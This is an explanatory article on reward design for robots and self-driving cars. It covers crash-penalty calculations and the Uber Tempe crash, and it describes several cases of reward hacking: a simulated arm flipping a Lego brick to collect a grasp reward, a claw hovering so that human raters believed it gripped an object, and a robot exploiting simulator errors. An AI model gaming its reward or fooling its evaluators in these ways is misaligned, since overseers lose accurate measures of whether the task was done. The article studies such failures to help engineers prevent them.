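Around round 500 of 15,000 training rounds, Fu and colleagues' robots had learned to stand still, and they started to walk only later. Standing still did not earn the best score the formula allowed. At a target of 0.9 metres per second, a motionless robot gains 18 points per step from the bonus and loses 18 for its speed error, so it scores about zero. The trotting robot in the table used about 40 watts, if the published energies are in joules. It gained 18 points and lost 1.4 for going slightly too fast and 1.6 for power, which leaves 15.

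Standing still would score as well as that trot only if the weight on power rose from 0.04 to about 0.4. Above that level, standing still would score higher, so a robot that stood still would be doing what the formula rewards. At lower weights, a robot that stands still has learned a poor solution, and more or better training could get it moving.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large actions to 15 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control problems. With a penalty weight of 1, robots given ordinary training often failed to learn the task at all. One example was a two-legged figure that had to run. In these cases, most of the score came from keeping the actions small.

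Freitag and colleagues then trained on the task reward alone and switched to the full formula later. On nearly all the tasks, this two-stage training did as well as ordinary training or better. Both ended with the same formula, so where two-stage training did better, ordinary training had missed a better solution that the formula allowed. The benefit came mainly from giving the search a good starting point, since performance dropped substantially when the researchers erased what the network had learned before the switch, while erasing the stored experience made little difference.

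They saw similar results with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal, follow a planned path and drive smoothly, but they ran no tests on hardware. Their result supports Hu and colleagues' suspicion that penalties can favour standing still. It also means that engineers who see a motionless robot have to compare its score with that of a robot that does the task before concluding that the reward function is bad.

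### Are effort terms necessary?

Penalties for effort can stop a robot from moving, which raises the question of whether engineers need them at all. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic answer so far, although it studied simulated people instead of robots. The researchers trained more than 500 policies to control a model of a human arm with 26 muscles. Each training run could take 12 to 72 hours.

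The simulated arm had to press a button of the right colour, point at a sphere in mid-air or follow a moving sphere. Selder and colleagues checked their conclusions on two further tasks, typing and steering a toy car with a joystick. The reward function had up to three parts: a bonus for completing the task, a penalty for the finger's distance from the target, and a penalty for effort. They compared four definitions of effort. All four penalised muscle commands, and three also penalised another quantity, such as jerk, joint acceleration or changes in torque.

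In the button task, the arm succeeded in fewer than 25% of trials if the formula lacked either the bonus or the distance penalty. With both, and no effort term, it succeeded in nearly every trial. With the distance penalty alone, the finger reached the correct button but touched its side without pressing it. In the typing task, the arm sometimes pushed at the keys from below.

Adding an effort term did not raise the success rate, and weights of 2 or more tended to lower it in the button task. With weights above 10, three of the four effort definitions either prevented the arm from completing the task or let it press only the nearest button. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 60 policies by the same group, found that a formula with only a bonus and an effort penalty produced no movement.

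Effort terms did correct some odd movements. With certain distance formulas and no effort term, the arm pressed the red button with the part of the finger nearest the hand, and often needed several attempts. A large enough effort weight stopped the arm from pressing the button this way. Selder and colleagues therefore recommend training without an effort term first and adding one if the arm trembles or moves erratically.

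The findings about the bonus and the distance penalty probably apply to robot arms too, because reaching for a target and then completing a task is much the same problem for both. The advice on effort is riskier to transfer. The simulated arm hangs from a fixed shoulder and can't fall over, it had no real gears or motors to damage, and a press counted as a success however rough it was. When the walking robots of Fu and colleagues and Kordos and colleagues were trained without an energy term, one tapped its feet and the other failed all five attempts at a real obstacle course. An engineer could still start without an effort term in simulation, but a policy that completes the task there isn't necessarily ready for hardware.

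### Cassie's toe

Leaving out a penalty damaged hardware in an experiment with Cassie, a two-legged robot. In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control*, Kim, Acosta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that chose where Cassie should put its feet. The policy used a height map of the ground from a depth camera, and a separate controller moved the legs.

When the reward function had no penalty for hitting the terrain with the front of the foot, Cassie learned to probe a step with its toe before climbing it. This worked in simulation but caused hardware failures on the real robot. Without a penalty for treading on edges, Cassie put its feet close to the edges of stairs and often slipped.

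The final reward function subtracts 1.5 points for each of these mistakes. The six positive terms in the published table add up to at most 1.5, so knocking a toe once cancels the most Cassie could score in that step.

Kim and colleagues don't explain why the probing developed, but it may have been useful. During training they shifted the height map by up to 3 centimetres to imitate camera errors, and touching a step would show where it really was. When Kordos and colleagues took away a Go2's height map, the robot similarly kept one leg far out in front of its body to feel for obstacles. The reward function hadn't changed, so the cause was the missing sensor information. Cassie's probing, too, was perhaps a sensible response to uncertainty, but without the collision penalty the reward function gave no weight to the damage.

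Detailed reports of such damage are hard to find. Selder and colleagues note that researchers rarely report the reward functions that failed before they found one that worked. Many teams probably also reject a bad policy before it reaches a robot.

Kordos and colleagues trained a Go2 policy without limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities. It appeared to cope with moderately difficult terrain, but it did so by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. The simulated robot exceeded the most often violated limit in 53% of control steps, compared with 0.5% for the policy trained with limits. They judged the policy trained without limits unfit for the real robot.

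### The overturned block

A reward term may cover the right part of a task but measure the wrong thing. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. When both bricks started on the table and only the finished stack earned a reward, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produced a stack. They therefore used reward shaping, adding rewards for steps that looked helpful so that the robot would learn faster.

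In the published version, the arm gets 0.125 points for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1.0 for stacking it. The program counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. While designing the reward, however, they had measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which let the arm collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

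DeepMind (2020) explained in a blog post that the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. The reward was a fixed amount once that face was more than 3 centimetres up, so raising the brick further after flipping it did not increase the reward. This detail comes from a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, which corrects the post's impression that a higher face earned more points.

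Popov and colleagues describe another failure in the same project that looks similar but has a different cause. The arm sometimes picked up the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the published rewards, holding the brick for all 150 time steps would earn at most 37.5 points from the grasping term, or 75 if the arm also earned the full reward for moving it close to the other brick. Policies that stacked reliably scored more than 100. If the earlier version had similar values, stacking would have earned more even under the faulty formula, but the arm had not learned to get past a brief loss of reward. Popov and colleagues later started some runs with the brick already in the gripper, which made learning faster and more reliable.

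The same kind of measuring error can occur when people give the scores. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) recounts an experiment in which people compared short videos of a robot claw and chose the better attempt at grasping an object. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to hover in front of the object, where it looked as if it had a grip. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In both experiments, the proxy matched real grasping well enough until the robot learned to satisfy the proxy without grasping the object.

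### Reward hacking and other causes

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a formal definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. It compares two reward functions, which here can be the formula that engineers wrote, *R*, and a perfect measure of what they want, *R\**. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

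expected return of A under *R* > expected return of B under *R*, and

expected return of A under *R\** < expected return of B under *R\**

Switching from B to A improves the score but makes the real result worse. For example, when energy had a high weight, the delivery robot's detour along a crowded pavement outscored the short cut, although the detour forced people into the road.

This definition is strict, because a single such pair of policies is enough to make a reward function hackable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. The definition therefore doesn't predict whether a particular robot will misbehave. That depends on which policies training finds.

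A faulty reward function doesn't explain every failure. To find the cause, engineers can take the behaviour they wanted, for instance from a hand-written controller, and score it with the same formula in the same simulator. If it scores higher than the learned behaviour, the formula ranks the two correctly and the search stopped at a poor solution. If it scores lower, engineers can then check whether the learned behaviour would also work on the real machine. The textbook suggests testing whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce a physically impossible movement, which would point to a bug in the simulator. If the simulator's physics is sound, the reward function either leaves out something that matters or measures the wrong thing.

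The table sorts the cases by their main cause.

| Behaviour | Described by | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probing steps with the toe | Kim and colleagues | missing term for collisions |
| Rapid tapping of the feet | Fu and colleagues | missing term for energy |
| Touching a button without pressing it | Selder and colleagues | missing term for completing the task |
| Flipping the brick | Popov and colleagues | bad proxy for a grasp |
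| Holding the claw in front of the camera | Dharna and colleagues | bad proxy for a grasp |
| Climbing with forces beyond the robot's limits | Kordos and colleagues | simulator error |
| Keeping actions small and failing the task | Freitag and colleagues | search stopped at a poor solution |
| Holding the brick without stacking it | Popov and colleagues | probably a search that stopped at a poor solution |

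Only a missing term or a bad proxy is a fault of the reward function alone, but several of these cases have more than one cause. If the simulator had broken Cassie's toe and ended the run, Cassie would have lost all its later rewards, and training might have removed the habit even without a collision penalty. The Go2 without limits could exploit the simulator only because nothing in its training discouraged extreme forces. Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but accept that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments together define the task.

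The distinction is still useful because a fix for one cause can make another worse. A penalty for collisions stopped Cassie from probing with its toe. But if a robot already stands still, another penalty would further discourage it from moving, and it needs a better start to its training instead. Problems caused by simulator errors require a more accurate simulator or firm limits on what the robot may do in simulation.

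Engineers can't detect a missing term or a bad proxy from the training score alone, because the score rises as the robot gets better at the unwanted behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises them to record real measures of the task separately from the reward. For the Lego arm, this could be the share of attempts that end with one brick on top of the other. Popov and colleagues' final policy achieved this in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

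## How large must the penalty for a collision be?

A collision penalty, like any other weight, matters only relative to the other terms in the formula. Knox and colleagues therefore test a driving reward, without training a car, by scoring a few imaginary trips and checking whether the ranking matches what people would prefer.

They tried the method on research papers from 2017 to 2020 about self-driving cars. The results describe research from that period, and the reward functions in those papers never controlled commercial cars. The method still works on newer reward functions.

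### A parked car and a crash

The simplest comparison is between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate scores for both under nine reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, spread evenly over the distance, and a collision deducts *C* points. A car that crashes halfway keeps the 50 points it has already earned, so it scores 50 − *C*. A parked car scores 0, so crashing scores higher than parking whenever *C* is below 50. If *C* is 20, for example, the crash scores 30.

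Part of the problem is that the car earns the same reward for every kilometre. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second. If the car earned its 100 points only on arrival, a crash halfway would score −*C*, which is worse than parking however small the penalty. But learning would be slower, because the car would get no points for partial progress.

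Penalties for delay can also make crashing the higher-scoring choice. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that loses points while stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses 0.1 points a second and a collision loses it 20, waiting more than 200 seconds loses more points than hitting the obstacle.

### How many kilometres per crash?

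Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a low standard, because real trips carry only a risk of crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore add a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and look for the indifference point. This is the level of risk at which the reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely and G is the score of a whole trip, then at the indifference point

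G(parked) = *p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

With a penalty of 1,000, the crash in the example scores −950, so the equation becomes

0 = 100*p* − 950(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = 9.5, or 9.5 safe trips for every crash. The safe trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed one covers 5, so driving and staying parked score the same at one crash per 100 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving.

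If a car earns the same number of points for each kilometre and scores zero when parked, the acceptable distance per crash is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, here 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 kilometres.

For comparison with human drivers, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) quotes an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States, and a figure of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for San Francisco. The table shows the penalties that would match these rates in the example.

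| Penalty *C* | Score of a crash halfway | Driving beats parking if the car crashes less than once per |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | any distance |
| 1,000 | −950 | 100 km |
| 248,000 | −247,950 | 24,800 km (San Francisco) |
| 8,290,000 | −8,289,950 | 829,000 km (US average) |
| 10,000,000 | −9,999,950 | 1,000,000 km |

A penalty that matches human safety is therefore tens of thousands of times larger than the reward for a whole trip. The published penalties were far smaller. Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they got by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the most cautious function would reward a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

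One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which probably makes the crash penalties even weaker relative to the rewards for progress, because the car receives those rewards before it crashes.

### A car that never moves

Engineers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low. An untrained car crashes often, and if each crash subtracts 10 million points from its reward, the car soon learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs.

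A reward function can produce a car that won't drive. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained an earlier driving system called Roach, whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. When they used more data for each update, training got stuck, and on many routes the car didn't drive at all, because standing still earned high rewards for position and orientation. They also describe a published reward function that contained only penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best possible policy under that function is to stay still. The function would pass the parked-car test perfectly, so passing the test doesn't show that a reward function is good.

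Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. In the example, a car that crashes every 10 kilometres early in training earns 100 points between crashes, so driving scores higher than parking only if the penalty is below 100. Once the car can drive 1,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty can rise to nearly 10,000 and driving will still score higher.

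If the car stops improving at one crash per 100,000 kilometres, a final penalty of 10 million will make it stay parked. That is the right decision by the standard the engineers chose, because the car isn't safe enough to drive.

Knox and colleagues propose this schedule but don't test it. Bohlinger and Peters's work on walking robots offers some support, since they raise their penalties from zero to full strength as the robot improves. But a collision penalty that starts at 100 and ends at 10 million grows 100,000-fold, and it is less clear that training would stay stable over that range.

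### Apple's self-play cars

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, trained a driving policy entirely through self-play, which means that one neural network controls all the vehicles in the simulated traffic and learns from all their experience. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres. A car earns 1 point for each waypoint and 1 for its final goal, plus small amounts for steady progress and lane keeping. A collision costs

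α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

The program draws α at random between 0 and 3 for each car, and the network receives the value as an input. Low values produce reckless drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues want them in the traffic so that the other cars learn to cope with them. After training, the researchers set α to 3 for safe driving.

On a six-minute trip at 10 metres per second, with three waypoints and a final goal, reaching the goal earns about 4.9 points. With α at 3, a crash halfway subtracts 4 points and leaves a total of about −1.6, so the reward function correctly scores a parked car higher than the crash. With α below about 1.45, which covers nearly half of the training range, the crash scores higher than the parked car.

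The indifference point for this trip is much less reassuring, at one crash per 3 kilometres even with the safest setting. To match the American average, the penalty would have to be about 1.1 million points instead of 4.

Yet the trained policy drove more than 3 million kilometres in simulation between incidents (collisions or leaving the road), about a million times the distance at the indifference point. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it in favourable conditions, with every car set to drive safely and no random disturbances to the cars' motion, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for human drivers. But even a much worse result would be far safer than the reward function requires.

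The indifference point measures how much risk a reward function permits when the only alternative is to stay parked. A car in traffic can usually brake or wait for a gap instead, and a few seconds' delay barely reduces its reward. A 4-point penalty is then enough to make avoiding the crash the better choice, so the crash rate depends mainly on how well the car has learned to drive.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide some evidence for this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained smaller networks by a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and also gave each car its own random penalties. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference.

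Sisask and colleagues found that 49% of collisions between vehicles involved at least one car with a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. They also found that if one driver had a low penalty, the other driver's penalty made little difference to the risk of a collision.

### CaRL and the cost of an unfinished route

CaRL, the driving system of Jaeger and colleagues, handles collisions differently. Its reward at each moment is

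reward = percentage of the route just completed × soft penalties − *T*

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the points for progress when, for example, the car speeds or drifts from the centre of its lane. A collision ends the run and adds a final penalty *T* of 1 point. A crash therefore lowers the car's score mainly because the car can no longer earn points for the rest of the route.

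If the car breaks no other rule, a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. CaRL fails the parked-car test in the same way as the older reward functions. It has no indifference point either, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. Jaeger and colleagues keep *T* small so that a beginner doesn't lose points for starting to drive.

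Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL in nuPlan, a simulator that uses recordings of real traffic. Its runs always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. A car that had finished had no reward left to lose, and the trained policies drove aggressively and paid less attention to collisions. The researchers therefore gave 60 of the 100 available points for getting through the 15 seconds without crashing or leaving the road, and kept 40 for progress. A car that crashes halfway now scores about 49.6 and a stationary car scores 60, so the reward function passes the parked-car test. However, driving still scores higher on average than standing still, even if nearly four trips in five end in such a crash.

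The table shows the results of both tests for the recent reward functions. The calculations assume a speed of 10 metres per second where speed matters, use the settings for evaluation or safe driving, and leave out small lane-keeping terms.

| Reward function | Trip | Safe arrival | Crash halfway | Parked | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 3.6 km, 4 goals | 4.9 | −1.6 | 0 | one crash per 3 km |
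| Sisask and colleagues | 0.4 km, 8 waypoints | 2.1 | −0.95 | 0 | one crash per 0.4 km |
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA simulator | 1 km | 100 | 49 | 0 | none, always prefers driving |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 0.15 km | 100 | 49.6 | 60 | one crash per 0.1 km |

Three of the four reward functions pass the parked-car test, but none comes close to requiring human-level safety. Judged by indifference points alone, the field has hardly improved since the survey.

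That verdict is too harsh on CaRL as a way to train a driver. Finishing the route without a crash earns the highest possible score, and a careful car loses little by taking longer, so the formula ranks good driving above bad driving. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach. The simulator's standard score also fails the parked-car test. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for infractions, so a parked car scores zero, less than a car that crashes halfway. Researchers who want a high score on it therefore have no reason to teach a car to decline a trip.

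The test matters more once a car has to decide whether to drive at all. Suppose thick fog would cause a crash halfway through every second trip. Driving would score an average of 74.5 under CaRL's formula in CARLA and about 1.7 under Apple's, while staying parked would score zero, so the car would drive under either formula. With a penalty of 10 million in the first worked example, the car would stay parked. If engineers use a reward function that fails this test, they need another way to keep the car parked in bad conditions.

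Engineers may also want a separate check on each manoeuvre. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner by self-play but checks the proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one.

A low crash rate in training may not carry over to other traffic, whatever the penalty. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions and road edges, with a more complex one that also covers comfort and lane keeping. Policies trained with either reward rarely caused collisions among cars that drove like them, but did much worse among cars that followed a standard rule-based model of human driving. According to the study, Apple's random penalties reduce this problem by exposing each car to many styles of driving.

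### When a term is missing

An indifference point covers only the outcomes that a reward function scores. If the function has no term for a quantity, it treats every value of that quantity as equally good. Knox and colleagues give passenger comfort as an example. Suppose one car brakes gently for every junction, another brakes hard at the last moment, and both arrive at the same time without a collision. A reward function with terms only for progress and collisions gives them the same score. If hard braking saves even a second, the car that brakes hard scores higher.

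Reward functions often had no term for comfort, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that left it out. More recent formulas usually have one, but it can be too weak to matter. In CARLA, CaRL's comfort limit allows braking at up to 20 metres per second squared. The best tyres in the simulator of Sisask and colleagues allow only about 13, so a car with those tyres could brake as hard as physically possible and still stay within CaRL's limit. Jaeger and colleagues explain that CARLA has no human reference values for comfort, so they chose wide limits that the car could keep to. In nuPlan, where they could base the limits on human driving, the braking limit is about 4.

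Sisask and colleagues tested how their cars behaved at stop and give-way lines when the reward formula had no penalty for crossing them. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a line, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not which car had priority, which could be dangerous around human drivers who expect them to follow the rules.

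Their formula also gave no reward for letting pedestrians cross. The car stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in another 71%. The car does not necessarily lose points for any of this, though many pedestrians would find it frightening.

Adding a term doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. The formula did penalise crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. The missing term for priority is harder to write because they haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way properly.

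A collision term can also leave out how bad the collision is. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They describe an alternative that multiplies the penalty by the squared speed plus 0.5. The penalty for a crash at 15 metres per second is then 50 times as large as for one at 2 metres per second. Under Apple's formula, with α at 3, it is only 1.4 times as large. Kilometres per crash has the same weakness as a measure, because a scratched bumper and a death each count as one crash.

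### Scoring in money

Terms for injuries, delay, fuel and comfort all need weights, and engineers have no obvious way to compare them. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The terms could then be added together, and a trip's score would be its expected net benefit or cost to everyone it affects.

Some of the harms a collision can cause already have published dollar values. Government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was 11.6 million dollars. Suppose a kilometre of driving brings one dollar of benefit after all other costs. Driving would then be worthwhile only if it caused less than one death per 11.6 million kilometres. Engineers could defend that penalty by citing the published figure, and anyone who wanted to change it would have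 to dispute the figure or the value of the trip.

Expressing penalties in money also makes double counting easier to see. If a formula has one term for collisions and another for repair costs, it may count the same dented door twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, and counting the damage to the car only once.

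Other outcomes are hard to assign a value to. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or prison time, and costs the police and courts money. Comfort is hard to value because passengers can suffer even when nothing goes wrong. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car stops safely, but for a moment the passenger doesn't know whether the driver has seen the danger. Passengers could rate each trip, but ratings are biased and asking for them every time is a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether people use the service again, which is easier to measure but also depends on the fare and the other transport available.

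## Can limits on braking and jerk make a vehicle more dangerous?

Limits on braking and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, make a ride more comfortable, but they can also stop a car from braking as hard as it needs to. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software limited both deceleration and jerk, and the car never braked hard before the impact.

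The crash is a well-documented example of engineers ranking smoothness above braking. Uber's engineers wrote these limits by hand rather than having the car learn them from a reward function, so this was not reward hacking.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below follows its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

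| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | bicycle | standing still |
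| 2.5 | 72 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | bicycle | in the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | bicycle | suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | the operator takes the wheel |

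The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was walking across the road. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lanes.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. The software then followed three rules:

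1. For one second, it held back any braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began.
2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

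In Tempe the third rule applied. The car therefore responded most gently when a crash was certain, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The rule, like a fixed collision penalty, did not depend on how severe the crash would be.

The final report describes the conditional rules above, but early news coverage gave a simpler account. The Los Angeles Times (2018) wrote, based on the preliminary findings, that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving.

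### How much the limits mattered

When action suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Without a jerk limit, the distance it needed to stop would have been

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ 14 ≈ 27 metres

A jerk limit lengthens this distance because the braking has to build up gradually. With a limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The table estimates what would have happened if the car had started braking immediately. It assumes that the brakes respond instantly, although real brakes have a slight delay.

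| Maximum deceleration | Maximum jerk | Stopping distance | Speed after 22 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit in 2018) | 40 m | 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 30 m | 38 km/h |
| 7 m/s² | none | 27 m | 29 km/h |
| 9 m/s² (police estimate of what the car could do on that road) | none | 21 m | 0 km/h |

The jerk limit mattered more than the deceleration limit. With jerk held to 5 m/s³, the car would have reached Herzberg before its deceleration got to 7 m/s², so raising the deceleration limit alone would have changed nothing. Using the preliminary report's figure of 1.3 seconds, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* estimated that braking could have cut the speed from 69 to 39 kilometres per hour.

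The car could have missed Herzberg without stopping completely, because slowing down would have given her more time to get out of its path. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system in 20 variations of her movement. The simulated car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard Volvo either avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed down considerably.

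Uber had switched off Volvo's system during automated driving. The two companies told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system.

The limits would probably have done no harm if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly. The car was 74 metres away from her 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even with both limits. Limits on braking and jerk make a car more dependent on early, accurate predictions, which Uber's software could not reliably make for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

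### False stops and missed pedestrians

Uber introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the vehicle behind may run into it. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents during automated driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

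Whether the car should brake depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, braking is the better choice when

*p* × cost of a missed pedestrian > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false stop

The threshold for braking is therefore

*p* = cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + cost of a missed pedestrian)

For a missed pedestrian, the calculation can again use the US value of a statistical life, 11.6 million dollars. The cost of a false stop is harder to estimate, but a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gives a rough guide. It examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of them with injuries. If each injury crash cost 500,000 dollars and each of the others 20,000, the average would be about 280 dollars per event. The 7,632 events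 include justified braking, so the cost of a false stop could be quite different.

At 300 dollars per false stop, the threshold is about 0.000026. The car should brake even if only one alarm in 39,000 is real.

Real detectors seldom give such precise probabilities, so engineers must also consider how often the detector is wrong at each setting. A more sensitive detector misses fewer pedestrians but causes more false stops. The error rates in the table are invented, and the costs are calculated for one real emergency per million kilometres. In the last column, an attentive operator prevents 99 of every 100 crashes that the car would not avoid on its own.

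| Detector setting | Emergencies missed | False stops per million km | Cost without an operator | Cost with an attentive operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | 10% | 100 | $1,190,000 | $42,000 |
| Medium sensitivity | 1% | 2,000 | $716,000 | $601,000 |
| High sensitivity | 0.1% | 20,000 | $6,012,000 | $6,000,000 |

Without an operator, medium sensitivity does the least harm overall. With an attentive operator, low sensitivity does by far the least, because a person catches most of the car's misses but can't undo its false stops. Uber's design was closest to low sensitivity with an attentive operator. If the operator stops watching the road, the harm from the low setting rises almost thirtyfold.

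Traffic also affects the choice. If a false stop cost 3,000 dollars, perhaps because the road was fast and crowded, low sensitivity would be cheapest even without an operator.

The car could also have started to brake within its jerk limit during the second of action suppression, an option between full braking and none. It would have slowed by only about 9 kilometres per hour by the end of that second, and it could then have released the brakes if the alarm proved false.

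### The operator and the company

The operator in Tempe was streaming a video on a mobile phone throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down again for five seconds. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

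The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety management. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and although cameras filmed the operators, investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the self-driving unit had no separate operational safety division or safety manager. The NTSB also found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of the testing were factors.

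The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system. It objected more strongly to the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, which it said increased the risk of testing on public roads. In a weighted reward function, a large enough collision penalty can outweigh a jerk penalty. Uber's limits allowed no such trade-off, so the system would not exceed them however severe the collision. A learned policy could behave the same way if its jerk penalty were too large, but the Tempe crash is not evidence that one has.

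### Emergency braking since Tempe

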